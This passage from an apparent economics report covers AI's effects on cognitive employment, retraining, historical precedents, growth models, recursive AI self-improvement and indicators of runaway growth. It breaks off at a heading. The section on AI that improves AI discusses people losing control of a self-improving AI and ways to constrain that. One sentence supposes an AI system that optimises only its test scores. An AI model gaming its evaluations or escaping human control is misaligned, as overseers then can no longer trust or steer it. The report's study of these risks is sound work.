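In the substantial scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by about 1.1 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030. Korinek and colleagues put normal quits much higher, at 0.63 percent of cognitive workers a month, or about 7.5 percent a year. That figure counts only people who become unemployed, not those who go straight to another employer. Firms could make the entire cut by not replacing one in seven of the workers who quit this way.

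This would avoid layoffs, but unemployment would still rise. Suppose 75 of every 1,000 office workers leave their jobs in a year, and employers normally hire 75 unemployed people to replace them. If employers want 11 fewer workers, they hire only 64, and 11 people who would have found office jobs have to look for other work. If employment keeps shrinking, another 11 join them the next year.

Unemployed workers take longer to find jobs outside their own group of occupations. Korinek and colleagues estimate from survey data that searching outside the group is only about a sixth as effective as searching within it. Among those who find work, 28 percent of former sales and office staff leave cognitive occupations, compared with 10 percent of former managers and professionals. By 2030 in the substantial scenario, other occupations have taken in about two thirds of the workers that cognitive occupations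 shed, and the rest have added to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, other occupations take in little more than a third.

Natural turnover can absorb the substantial scenario's job losses but not the extreme scenario's. The extreme scenario's average decline of about 6 percent a year is also below normal turnover, but the model's equations imply that the number of cognitive workers firms want, before wages adjust, falls by about 14 percent during 2029 alone. Turnover also slows when jobs are scarce, because people stay in the jobs they have. In the model, if unemployed workers became half as likely to find a job, quits would drop from 7.5 to about 5.5 percent a year.

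The model leaves out retirement and young people's choice of career, which have historically accounted for much of the shift in employment between occupations. An 18-year-old who trains as an electrician instead of an accountant never needs retraining. Adjusting this way makes a slow decline much easier to absorb, but it is hard on people who have just qualified for office work and find fewer openings.

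### Where new work comes from

Displaced workers can move into existing jobs, and over longer periods the economy also creates new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) guided the scenarios' assumptions about new tasks. It estimates that from 1987 to 2017 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.70 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. Over the previous four decades, the two effects had roughly balanced.

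Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, tracked new work using the job titles the Census Bureau added to its lists over the decades. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 held job titles that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst. New titles appeared faster where inventions made an occupation's output more useful, but automation did not have that effect. This is good evidence that new work depends on the kind of technology firms adopt, rather than on chance alone.

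The pace of change is less reassuring. If 60 percent of employment moved into new job titles over 78 years, the share in older titles shrank by only about 1.2 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, AI automates roughly 2.3 percent of the economy's work each year, about three times the rate Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1987 to 2017. New tasks replace a quarter of that, or nearly 0.6 percent a year. Even this seemingly pessimistic assumption requires new work to appear faster than it did in recent decades.

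The type of new work has also changed. Before 1980, much of it was middle-wage work in factories and offices. Since then, Autor and colleagues find, it has been mostly professional work or low-paid services. A displaced clerk may well see plenty of new jobs but qualify only for those that pay less.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Governments can help workers make these moves, with mixed success. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) combined more than 200 studies of job training, subsidised employment and similar programmes around the world. On average, the programmes raised participants' chance of having a job by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year afterwards and by 5 to 12 points after more than two years. The gains from training in particular took time to appear.

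The American record for displaced workers is less consistent. Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for people who lose jobs to imports. Some case investigators approve more applications than others, so he could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage disappeared by the end. But in a randomised trial of the government's main training programmes for adults and displaced workers, access to training funds did not raise earnings within 30 months.

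Wage insurance temporarily pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages, which encourages them to start work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied workers who had lost their jobs to trade, comparing those just old enough to qualify, at 50, with those slightly too young. As Karger and colleagues report, the insurance shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, raised cumulative earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself.

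Effects of this size would help in the substantial scenario, where the typical problem is a slow move to a worse-paid job. They would help less if millions of people were looking for work at once. In a large French experiment with job-search assistance (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013), some participants got jobs at the expense of others who had received no help. Wage insurance could have the same flaw, because it speeds up job searches without creating jobs.

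### Two precedents

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares output and wages in industrialising Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. On this evidence, British workers as a group eventually did very well, but someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 before wages began to catch up. Other historians, using different price data, find that wages began to rise earlier.

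The pause hurt some workers much more than others. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, and most of those jobs were gone by 1850. Weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half. Many of them never recovered, though their grandchildren benefited from industrialisation.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth largely to a shortage of capital. New machines raised the demand for investment, profits took a growing share of income, and wages rose quickly only after enough capital had accumulated. Korinek and colleagues' model has a similar mechanism. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9 percent below the no-AI path if capital responds weakly and 30 percent above it if investors can add any amount at an unchanged price. Modern capital markets are much larger than those of 1800, which makes a sixty-year pause unlikely, but even a pause of several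 years would be hard on workers with mortgages.

The second, more recent precedent is the rise in imports from China, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimate eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 1 percent of adults, so the change was manageable for the country by this report's working thresholds.

The surge in imports was not manageable for many factory towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2013 that where import competition was strongest, employment and household income fell, and government payments replaced only about a tenth of the lost income. Few people moved away. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that the damage was still visible in 2019, almost a decade after the surge had levelled off.

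Autor, Dorn, Hanson and others then followed individual workers in *Places versus People* (2025). The affected towns adjusted within about a decade. The number of jobs more than recovered after 2010, mainly in services such as health care, education and retail. But the former factory workers largely did not adjust, and most of the people who took the new jobs had been too young to work when the factories closed.

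The substantial scenario removes about 1.1 million cognitive jobs a year, roughly six times the pace of the losses to Chinese imports. Office workers have some advantages. They are spread across large cities with many employers, and in the scenario wages outside cognitive work rise by 6 percent relative to the no-AI path, so other industries are competing for staff. Even so, both precedents suggest that the change would be manageable for the country over a decade or more, but that a fifty-year-old claims processor could still suffer permanent losses.

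### If AI takes the new tasks too

In the past, people did new kinds of work partly because no machine could do it yet. A power loom could weave but could not keep the factory's accounts. AI is much more general, and a system that can learn most office tasks may learn a new task soon after someone invents it. The record of new job titles would then be a poor guide to the future.

The manageable path remains plausible for the next few years even if this objection is right. If AI leaves no new tasks for people in the substantial scenario, with nothing else changed, the model's equations imply that cognitive employment falls by about 6 percent by 2030 instead of 4. That is still well below normal turnover. Most displaced workers in the scenario move into nursing, construction and other existing jords that AI cannot do without capable robots. The objection is much more serious if AI also spreads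 quickly, as in the extreme scenario, or if robots start to do those jobs.

Some economists reply that people will always have work because computing power is limited. Even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. This reasoning holds for jobs but not for pay. Pascual Restrepo shows in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that once AI can do all the work people do, a person's wage cannot stay above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that cost fell by 22 percent a year, the recent rate Aghion and Bunel cite for computing, the ceiling on wages would halve about every three years.

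Customers may also prefer a person. Many parents would not leave a toddler with a machine, however competent, and people with higher incomes can spend more on teachers, carers and live performers. This demand exists, but nobody knows whether it could create enough jobs for tens of millions of former office workers at wages they would accept.

The most practical reply is that people have a head start on new tasks, because AI systems learn largely from records of people doing a task, and a new task has no such records at first. A head start of ten years would make an eighteen-month training course worthwhile for almost anyone. With only two years, a worker would have to retrain almost as soon as the first course had paid off.

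## How growth could run away

If AI learned new tasks almost as soon as people invented them, it could also learn to build machines and do research. Each improvement could then fund or produce the next, so growth would reinforce itself. But an economy can also grow very fast for a few years without this feedback loop. In that case, known as a level effect, output rises quickly to a new level and then growth returns to an ordinary pace.

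### Fast growth without a feedback loop

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year, but this is almost entirely a level effect. In 2030 the stock of ideas, the knowledge that makes workers more productive, is only 0.61 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

Growth is high because AI is spreading. During 2029 the share of the economy's work done with AI rises from 17 to 30 percent, and the saving on each task also grows. By the simple rule, AI's contribution to TFP doubles that year, from about 7 to 14 percent. Investors also build a lot of equipment to go with it. If AI stopped spreading and improving at the start of 2030, the model's equations imply that growth would fall to about 2.5 percent once investment and employment had settled. If AI instead went on to do all cognitive work at the same saving per task, TFP would end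 up about 30 percent above the no-AI path and stay there.

The stock of ideas hardly responds because Korinek and colleagues give research the same share of GDP with or without AI, about 4 percent by 2030. An economy that is 32 percent larger therefore does 32 percent more research. That raises the growth rate of ideas by at most 32 percent, from 1.67 percent a year to 2.2 percent. Most of the extra GDP also arrives in the last two years, which leaves little time for discoveries to accumulate. Even if research stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 percent larger, and half of that gain would take roughly 15 years.

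New ideas in the model also make people more productive but never automate their work. Because the model leaves out this feedback from new ideas to automation, Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound.

### Machines that make machines

In an ordinary economy, investment alone cannot keep growth going. A tenth excavator adds little to a building site with nine drivers. If machines could also do the drivers' work, and everyone else's, the tenth excavator would be as useful as the first, and output would be proportional to the amount of capital:

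Y = AK

Here Y is yearly output, K is capital, and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose people save and invest a share *s* of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by *s*Y − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

growth = *s*A − δ

In Korinek and colleagues' model, capital is worth 3.5 times yearly output, so A is 1/3.5, or 0.286. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 0.25 × 0.286 − 0.05, or about 2 percent. Machines would be doing all the work, and the economy would grow no faster than it does now. The results are very different if capital becomes more productive or people save more:

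| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 25 percent saving | Growth with 40 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.286, as now | 2.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 0.571, twice as high | 9.3 percent | 17.9 percent |
| 1.143, four times as high | 23.6 percent | 40.7 percent |

A measures how quickly a machine produces output worth its own price. At 0.286, this takes three and a half years, and at 1.143, less than eleven months. A chip that does a lawyer's work might earn back its price that fast, but chips also become obsolete quickly. If capital produced its own value every year and people saved 40 percent of output, growth would be 35 percent with depreciation of 5 percent, but only 15 percent with depreciation of 25 percent.

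Saving could well rise. Capital now receives about 40 percent of income, and in the model its owners earn a return of 6.5 percent after depreciation. If capital received all income, the same equipment would return nearly 24 percent, and people would have a much stronger reason to invest.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of this kind and concludes that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even if people still did all the research. This is true as long as the automated equipment is much more productive than today's average capital, a lot of which is houses and office buildings.

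Growth from this loop is fast but steady. It accelerates only if A keeps rising, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017. If technical progress raised A by 2 percent a year, growth at a 25 percent saving rate would climb from 2 to 9 percent over 35 years and keep rising. They found that automating research as well could, under some conditions, produce a singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date. No real economy can do that, so a singularity in a model means that growth keeps rising until something the equations leave out stops it.

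Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI automates the simplest first, then increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity of the work people can do, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, even as output soars. If enough harder work always remains, wages can keep rising. But wages can also fall long before full automation if capital is too scarce, as in Korinek and colleagues' model.

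The obvious obstacle is that most of the work in making machines is physical. Software cannot mine copper, pour concrete or repair power lines without capable robots. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks would become weak links, and extra machines would again add less and less.

Energy and land are scarce too. At 18 percent growth, the economy would be 27 times as large after 20 years and would need 27 times the energy unless each dollar of output used less. But scarcity would not necessarily stop growth early. If land and minerals always received 5 percent of income, each unit of capital would produce about 15 percent less by the time capital had grown 27-fold, and growth would have slowed from 18 to 14 percent. Growth would slow much more if land or energy were hard to replace, because their share of spending would then rise as they became scarcer.

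### Ideas that pay for more research

New ideas raise output, and a richer economy can afford more research. Economists often describe the production of ideas with this equation:

dA/dt = νR^λ A^φ

A now stands for the stock of ideas, R for research effort and ν for a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

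g = νR^λ A^(φ − 1)

If φ is below 1 and research effort stays the same, growth slows as ideas accumulate. Now suppose that 1 percent more ideas leads to θ percent more research effort, so that R rises in proportion to A^θ. Substituting this into the equation gives

g ∝ A^(λθ − (1 − φ))

Growth therefore accelerates only if λθ is greater than 1 − φ. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λθ is smaller, growth fades.

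Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 1 − φ is 3.1 for the American economy as a whole when λ is 1. By that estimate, research effort has had to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year. For growth to accelerate, a 1 percent rise in TFP would have to increase research effort by more than 3.1 percent.

As long as people do the research, it brings in almost none. A richer country spends more on research, but researchers' salaries rise along with everyone else's, so the same share of GDP pays for about the same number of researchers. AI could change this. Suppose machines did all the research and their price did not rise with wages. Once investment had caught up, a 1 percent rise in TFP would raise GDP, and with it the amount of research, by 1 percent divided by the labour share. The less production depends on labour, the stronger the loop becomes:

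| Labour share of income | Extra research from 1 percent more TFP | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.7 percent | Fades |
| 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario | 2.2 percent | Fades |
| 30 percent | 3.3 percent | Accelerates |
| 20 percent | 5.0 percent | Accelerates |

On these assumptions, the tipping point is a labour share of about 32 percent. Automating production and automating research reinforce each other, because higher total factor productivity attracts more capital when more of production is automated.

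An economy could pass this tipping point without anyone noticing for years. With a labour share of 20 percent and TFP growth starting at 1 percent a year, the equation implies that TFP growth would take about 26 years to double. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, doubling would take 52 years, but the tipping point would not move, because the historical data determine only the ratio of 1 − φ to λ. Limits on dividing research among many parallel workers, which Epoch AI has examined for AI, could therefore delay an explosion without preventing it.

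The time experiments take is also a constraint. Ten thousand AI agronomists would still have to wait a season to see how a new crop grows. Bloom's figure of 3.1 is an average across fields in the whole economy, and the loop would be more dangerous in a field where experiments are quick and progress is already fast.

### AI that improves AI

AI research is the best candidate for runaway growth, since researchers do most of it on computers. One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less computing power by 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help researchers find still better algorithms.

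Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on three links:

1. **From research to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments. One percent more research therefore brings about 1 percent better algorithms, compared with only about 0.3 percent more TFP in the economy as a whole.
2. **From algorithms to capability.** One percent better algorithms add about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.
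3. **From capability to research.** Each extra point on the index makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

For the loop to sustain itself, the third figure has to be at least 15 percent. At 15 percent, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms would add 0.065 points, which would raise research productivity by about 1 percent and so improve algorithms by another 1 percent. Progress would continue without additional staff or chips, and at any higher figure it would accelerate.

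Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. That is probably too high. Technical workers whom Joel Becker surveyed in 2026 said AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a doubling would be less than 5 percent a point. Research also needs chips, so doubling researchers' productivity would not double research output.

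At 9 percent a point, the loop has 0.56 times the strength it needs to sustain itself, but it still speeds up progress considerably. An outside improvement, such as one from hiring more researchers, leads to a second improvement 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. Together, they add up to 2.3 times the original improvement. Without further outside help, each improvement is smaller than the last and progress slows.

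This is weak reassurance, because the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19 percent, above the threshold. The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that range widely. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year:

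| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9 percent a point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15 percent | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13 percent | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7 percent | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers every stage of making a model and would mean the loop can already sustain itself. But AI companies now devote much more computing power to AI that writes their code, so research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, which would weaken the loop. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and a member of his team call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

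The test becomes simpler if AI does all of the research. Algorithms that are twice as efficient would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The loop would accelerate if 1 percent more research made algorithms more than 1 percent better. Cunningham's estimate of about 1 percent is right at that threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the gain is probably above 1 percent. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research might create far more advanced ones within months, using only existing chips.

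### What could stop the software loop

Chips are the most serious constraint, because AI systems doing research would need them both to think of ideas and to test them. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other preparatory work. A thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Careful reasoning might replace some experiments, but nobody knows how many. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies divide their spending between staff and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

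Some improvements also work only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency had risen about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such discoveries would soon help much less. But companies may have found these algorithms because they were looking for methods that suited the bigger runs they planned. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different ones.

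AI may also be good only at the easier parts of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Many researchers say such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A loop that depends on easy improvements can stop abruptly. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to zero, the total would fall only by half. The loop would then stop, after a temporary spurt of growth that had looked like the start of an explosion.

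The need for better data is another possible limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Filtering out bad text brings mostly a one-time gain. AI could help design new exercises for models to learn from, but developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

### From better AI to a growing economy

Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can cause it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields as a network in which progress in one speeds up progress in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

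Cunningham and colleagues write a version of this condition as a sum of three terms: the software loop, the effect of spending AI's earnings on more data and bigger training runs, and the effect of spending them on more computing power for research. AI progress accelerates if the terms add up to more than 1. If the software loop's strength is 0.56, the other two have to add more than 0.44. The earnings can be a single company's revenue, so the spending loops can start well before AI has much effect on GDP. They are slower than the software loop, however, because factories have to make the chips and utilities have to power them.

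In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The six years begin only once AI has fully automated software research.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment in chips and algorithms determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips. The result depends on continued investment. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If the $800 billion that the five big technology companies are investing this year doubled every year, it would exceed current American GDP in a little over five years. Long before then, either AI would have to be raising output enormously or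 the spending would have to slow.

Even an explosion in AI research might leave most of the economy growing at an ordinary rate. To speed up its own development, AI mainly has to be good at writing programs and improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in such narrow abilities than in the broad ones that most jobs require. AI might solve famous problems in mathematics while still handling a building dispute or an angry customer badly. The affected share in Korinek and colleagues' model would then hardly change. Much depends on whether narrow progress would lead to broader abilities. An AI system optimizing only its test scores might find a way to learn new jobs from a few examples, and the affected share could then rise very quickly.

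### How likely is an explosion?

*Explosive growth* usually means growth about ten times as fast as today's, or more than 30 percent a year for the world economy. That is far above the runaway path's threshold of about 6 percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The main reason is that doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. In the past, a richer economy could buy more machines but not more people. If it can also buy AI workers, nothing in a standard model limits growth.

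That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share the same basic structure and mostly leave out limits from energy, regulation and slow experiments. People who believe the models can therefore still think explosive growth is fairly unlikely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson, who tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

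Estimates for AI progress alone are often higher. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps manufacture more of them. These are the chances that a loop would be strong enough once AI had automated the research, and they don't cover when that will happen. In a forecasting exercise from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

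No one has published an estimate of the probability that a feedback loop will put the economy on the runaway path by 2030. That probability must be lower than the probability that AI research accelerates by then, because the acceleration would also have to extend to broad abilities, and firms would have to use those abilities. A level effect like the one in the extreme scenario would not need this acceleration, so it is the shorter route to the runaway path.

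### Holding back the pace

Each of these loops depends on decisions people could make differently. A company can pause training or refuse to let AI direct research, and a government can limit data centre construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to develop ways to "steer and constrain" such an explosion, because capabilities could grow too fast for society to keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control of it, though Anthropic is using AI to speed up its own research.

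It is possible to slow AI down without stopping it. When a loop is close to sustaining itself, small changes in its strength have large effects. A loop with a strength of 0.9 multiplies each outside improvement by ten in total, while one with a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by only five. A modest delay in approving new models could weaken the loop in this way, because companies would earn less from them and could buy fewer chips.

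A pause in training might accomplish less than it seems to. If the stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, a company that stopped training for a year could resume with more than three times as much computing power and catch up quickly. The year would still give people time to adjust. But to slow progress afterward, a pause would also have to limit growth in the stock of chips.

Competition makes any pause harder. In a period of rapid acceleration, a company or country with a slight lead could soon have vastly better AI than its rivals. A pause of a few months would therefore set a developer back the most just when slowing down was most valuable. Few companies would pause unless they trusted their competitors to do the same.

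That trust would need evidence, and outsiders have very little. AI companies do not publish how much of their research spending goes to running AI researchers, one of the most useful numbers for judging the software loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers urgently get a better view of such work. Data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and use a lot of electricity, so an agreement to limit chips would be easier to check than one to limit research on algorithms.

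Public opposition is already slowing construction somewhat. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion, only about a tenth of what the five big technology companies are investing this year. Governments could slow construction far more. The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone, but it reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model with new policy measures. This leads Cunningham and colleagues to expect stronger political barriers than they otherwise would.

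## Choosing indicators and weighing what they show

Outsiders can't see how much research AI does inside AI companies, so most people will have to judge the economy's path from figures on AI use, investment, pay and growth. Many of these figures would look much the same on the slow, manageable and runaway paths.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator can help tell the paths apart if the values they imply for it on a set date differ by more than its ordinary ups and downs. Average wages are a poor indicator because, in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, they can end up well above or well below the no-AI path, depending on how readily investors add equipment. A wage gain of 2 percent could therefore come from any path. The pay of office workers relative to everyone else is a much better indicator. By 2030 it falls by less than 1 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent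 in the substantial one and 34 percent in the extreme one.

A good indicator also changes early. Leading indicators change before output and jobs do, and lagging indicators change with them or afterwards. The share of work done with AI is a leading indicator, because it differs between the scenarios well before GDP does. But early measures are less conclusive. AI use could rise sharply and still save firms very little, whereas a lasting fall in employment is part of the definition of the runaway path.

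The source of a measurement matters. Anthropic's engineers reported a much larger gain from AI than the technical workers in Joel Becker's survey did. Anthropic sells AI, so the survey deserves more weight. Some figures exist only inside AI companies, and those are most useful when outsiders can check the method.

Finally, the measure should be hard to game. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a popular test, and a firm can describe ordinary software as AI to impress investors. Payroll records are harder to manipulate, because a firm that exaggerated its wage bill would owe more tax.

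In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal sort possible indicators into seven families: inputs (such as computing power), technology, output, financial markets, industries, income distribution and international effects. They don't expect any single indicator to have a sharp boundary that marks a transformed economy. Choosing indicators from several families lowers the risk that they all fail for the same reason.

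### How far a reading should move the odds

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is on one path than on another. Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your updated odds. If the ratio is 1, even a striking observation doesn't help you choose between the two paths.

Suppose someone gives the slow, manageable and runaway paths probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent. The three Anthropic scenarios can stand in for the paths, with growth in 2029 of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent. Other causes push growth up or down by about 2 points in a typical year. If those disturbances follow a bell curve, the relative likelihood of a reading *x* on a path with expected growth μ is

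e^(−(x − μ)² / (2 × 2²))

For a reading of 5 percent, this gives:

| | Slow | Manageable | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before, percent | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Expected growth in 2029, percent | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Relative likelihood of 5 percent | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.000001 |
| Probability before × likelihood | 17.2 | 44.1 | 0.00002 |
| Probability after, percent | 28 | 72 | 0 |

The likelihood ratio between the manageable and slow paths is 0.98 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. That usefully shifts the odds toward the manageable path, but there is still a substantial chance, 28 percent, that the economy is on the slow path and had a good year.

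In 2026 the same reading is much weaker evidence, because the three paths nearly coincide. The model's equations imply growth of roughly 2.2, 2.7 and 3.6 percent that year. If the paths were identical, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probabilities would stay at 40, 45 and 15. A reading of 5 percent would change them to about 30, 46 and 24, and even this overstates the evidence, because the small gaps between the paths depend on starting values that nobody has measured well. A more ordinary reading of 2.5 percent would barely change the probabilities in 2026, to 41, 46 and 13, but in 2029 it would change them to 72, 28 and 0.

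The zero for the runaway path rules out only the extreme scenario. The path also includes economies like the British government's Transformation Economy, where heavy job losses hold growth down. If 5 of the 15 points belonged to such an economy, with growth of 2 percent, the reading of 5 percent would leave the runaway path at about 3 percent. It therefore makes sense to read growth alongside employment.

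The same arithmetic helps in choosing indicators. Let *d* be the gap between two paths divided by the usual noise. A typical reading multiplies the odds in favour of the true path by about e^(d²/2). For growth in 2029, the gap between the slow and manageable paths is 3 points and the noise is 2, so *d* is 1.5 and the odds roughly triple. If the gap were half the noise, the odds would rise by 13 percent, and it would take about nine independent readings to triple them.

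### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known set of indicators for runaway growth comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he asks whether computing could push growth above 20 percent a year, his definition of a singularity. He argues that this depends on whether information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace labour and other inputs. If it can, the economy increasingly uses information capital to make more of it, and growth accelerates. If it can't, even very fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering because the other inputs limit growth.

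He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data:

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity of substitution above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
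| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It grew, mostly through intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Productivity rises outside the computer industry, in case statistics miss better computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

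Nordhaus also looked at whether people spend a growing share of their money on the goods that become cheaper fastest, which would let fast-improving industries raise overall growth. Across 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, that share fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year.

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the trend since 2000 continued, the share would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test gives a date more than a century away. Nordhaus (2021) is the published version, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about it, summarises its conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

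Nordhaus's dates assume that the trend continues at its past pace, an assumption rejected by people who expect a break in the trend. His boundary is also too high for the runaway path, because in the extreme scenario a level effect takes growth far past that path's threshold while capital receives only 55 percent of income. The tests are better at detecting self-sustaining growth than at giving early warning of this kind of surge.

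Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests every month. It keeps three: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity test and the test for missing productivity because both are hard to measure regularly. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because economists can't be sure which way it would move. The ratio rises from 3.5 to about 4.1 by 2030 in the extreme scenario, but it would fall if machines later did all the work and became much more productive, because each unit of capital would then produce more.

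The tracker adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and the share of spending on a product that goes to capital rather than labour, counted across its whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would make machines without human labour. In July 2026, the Lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall.

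The Lab decides these ratings by rule. It fits a statistical model to each series up to 2019, simulates how the series could have moved since then, and compares the actual values with the simulations. A value above 80 percent of the simulations is mild evidence, and one above 95 percent is strong evidence. The rule prevents the researchers from changing their standards when new data arrive. But the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Capital's share of income is one such series, and its rating shows the continuation of a trend that began long before modern AI.

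### Interest rates and share prices

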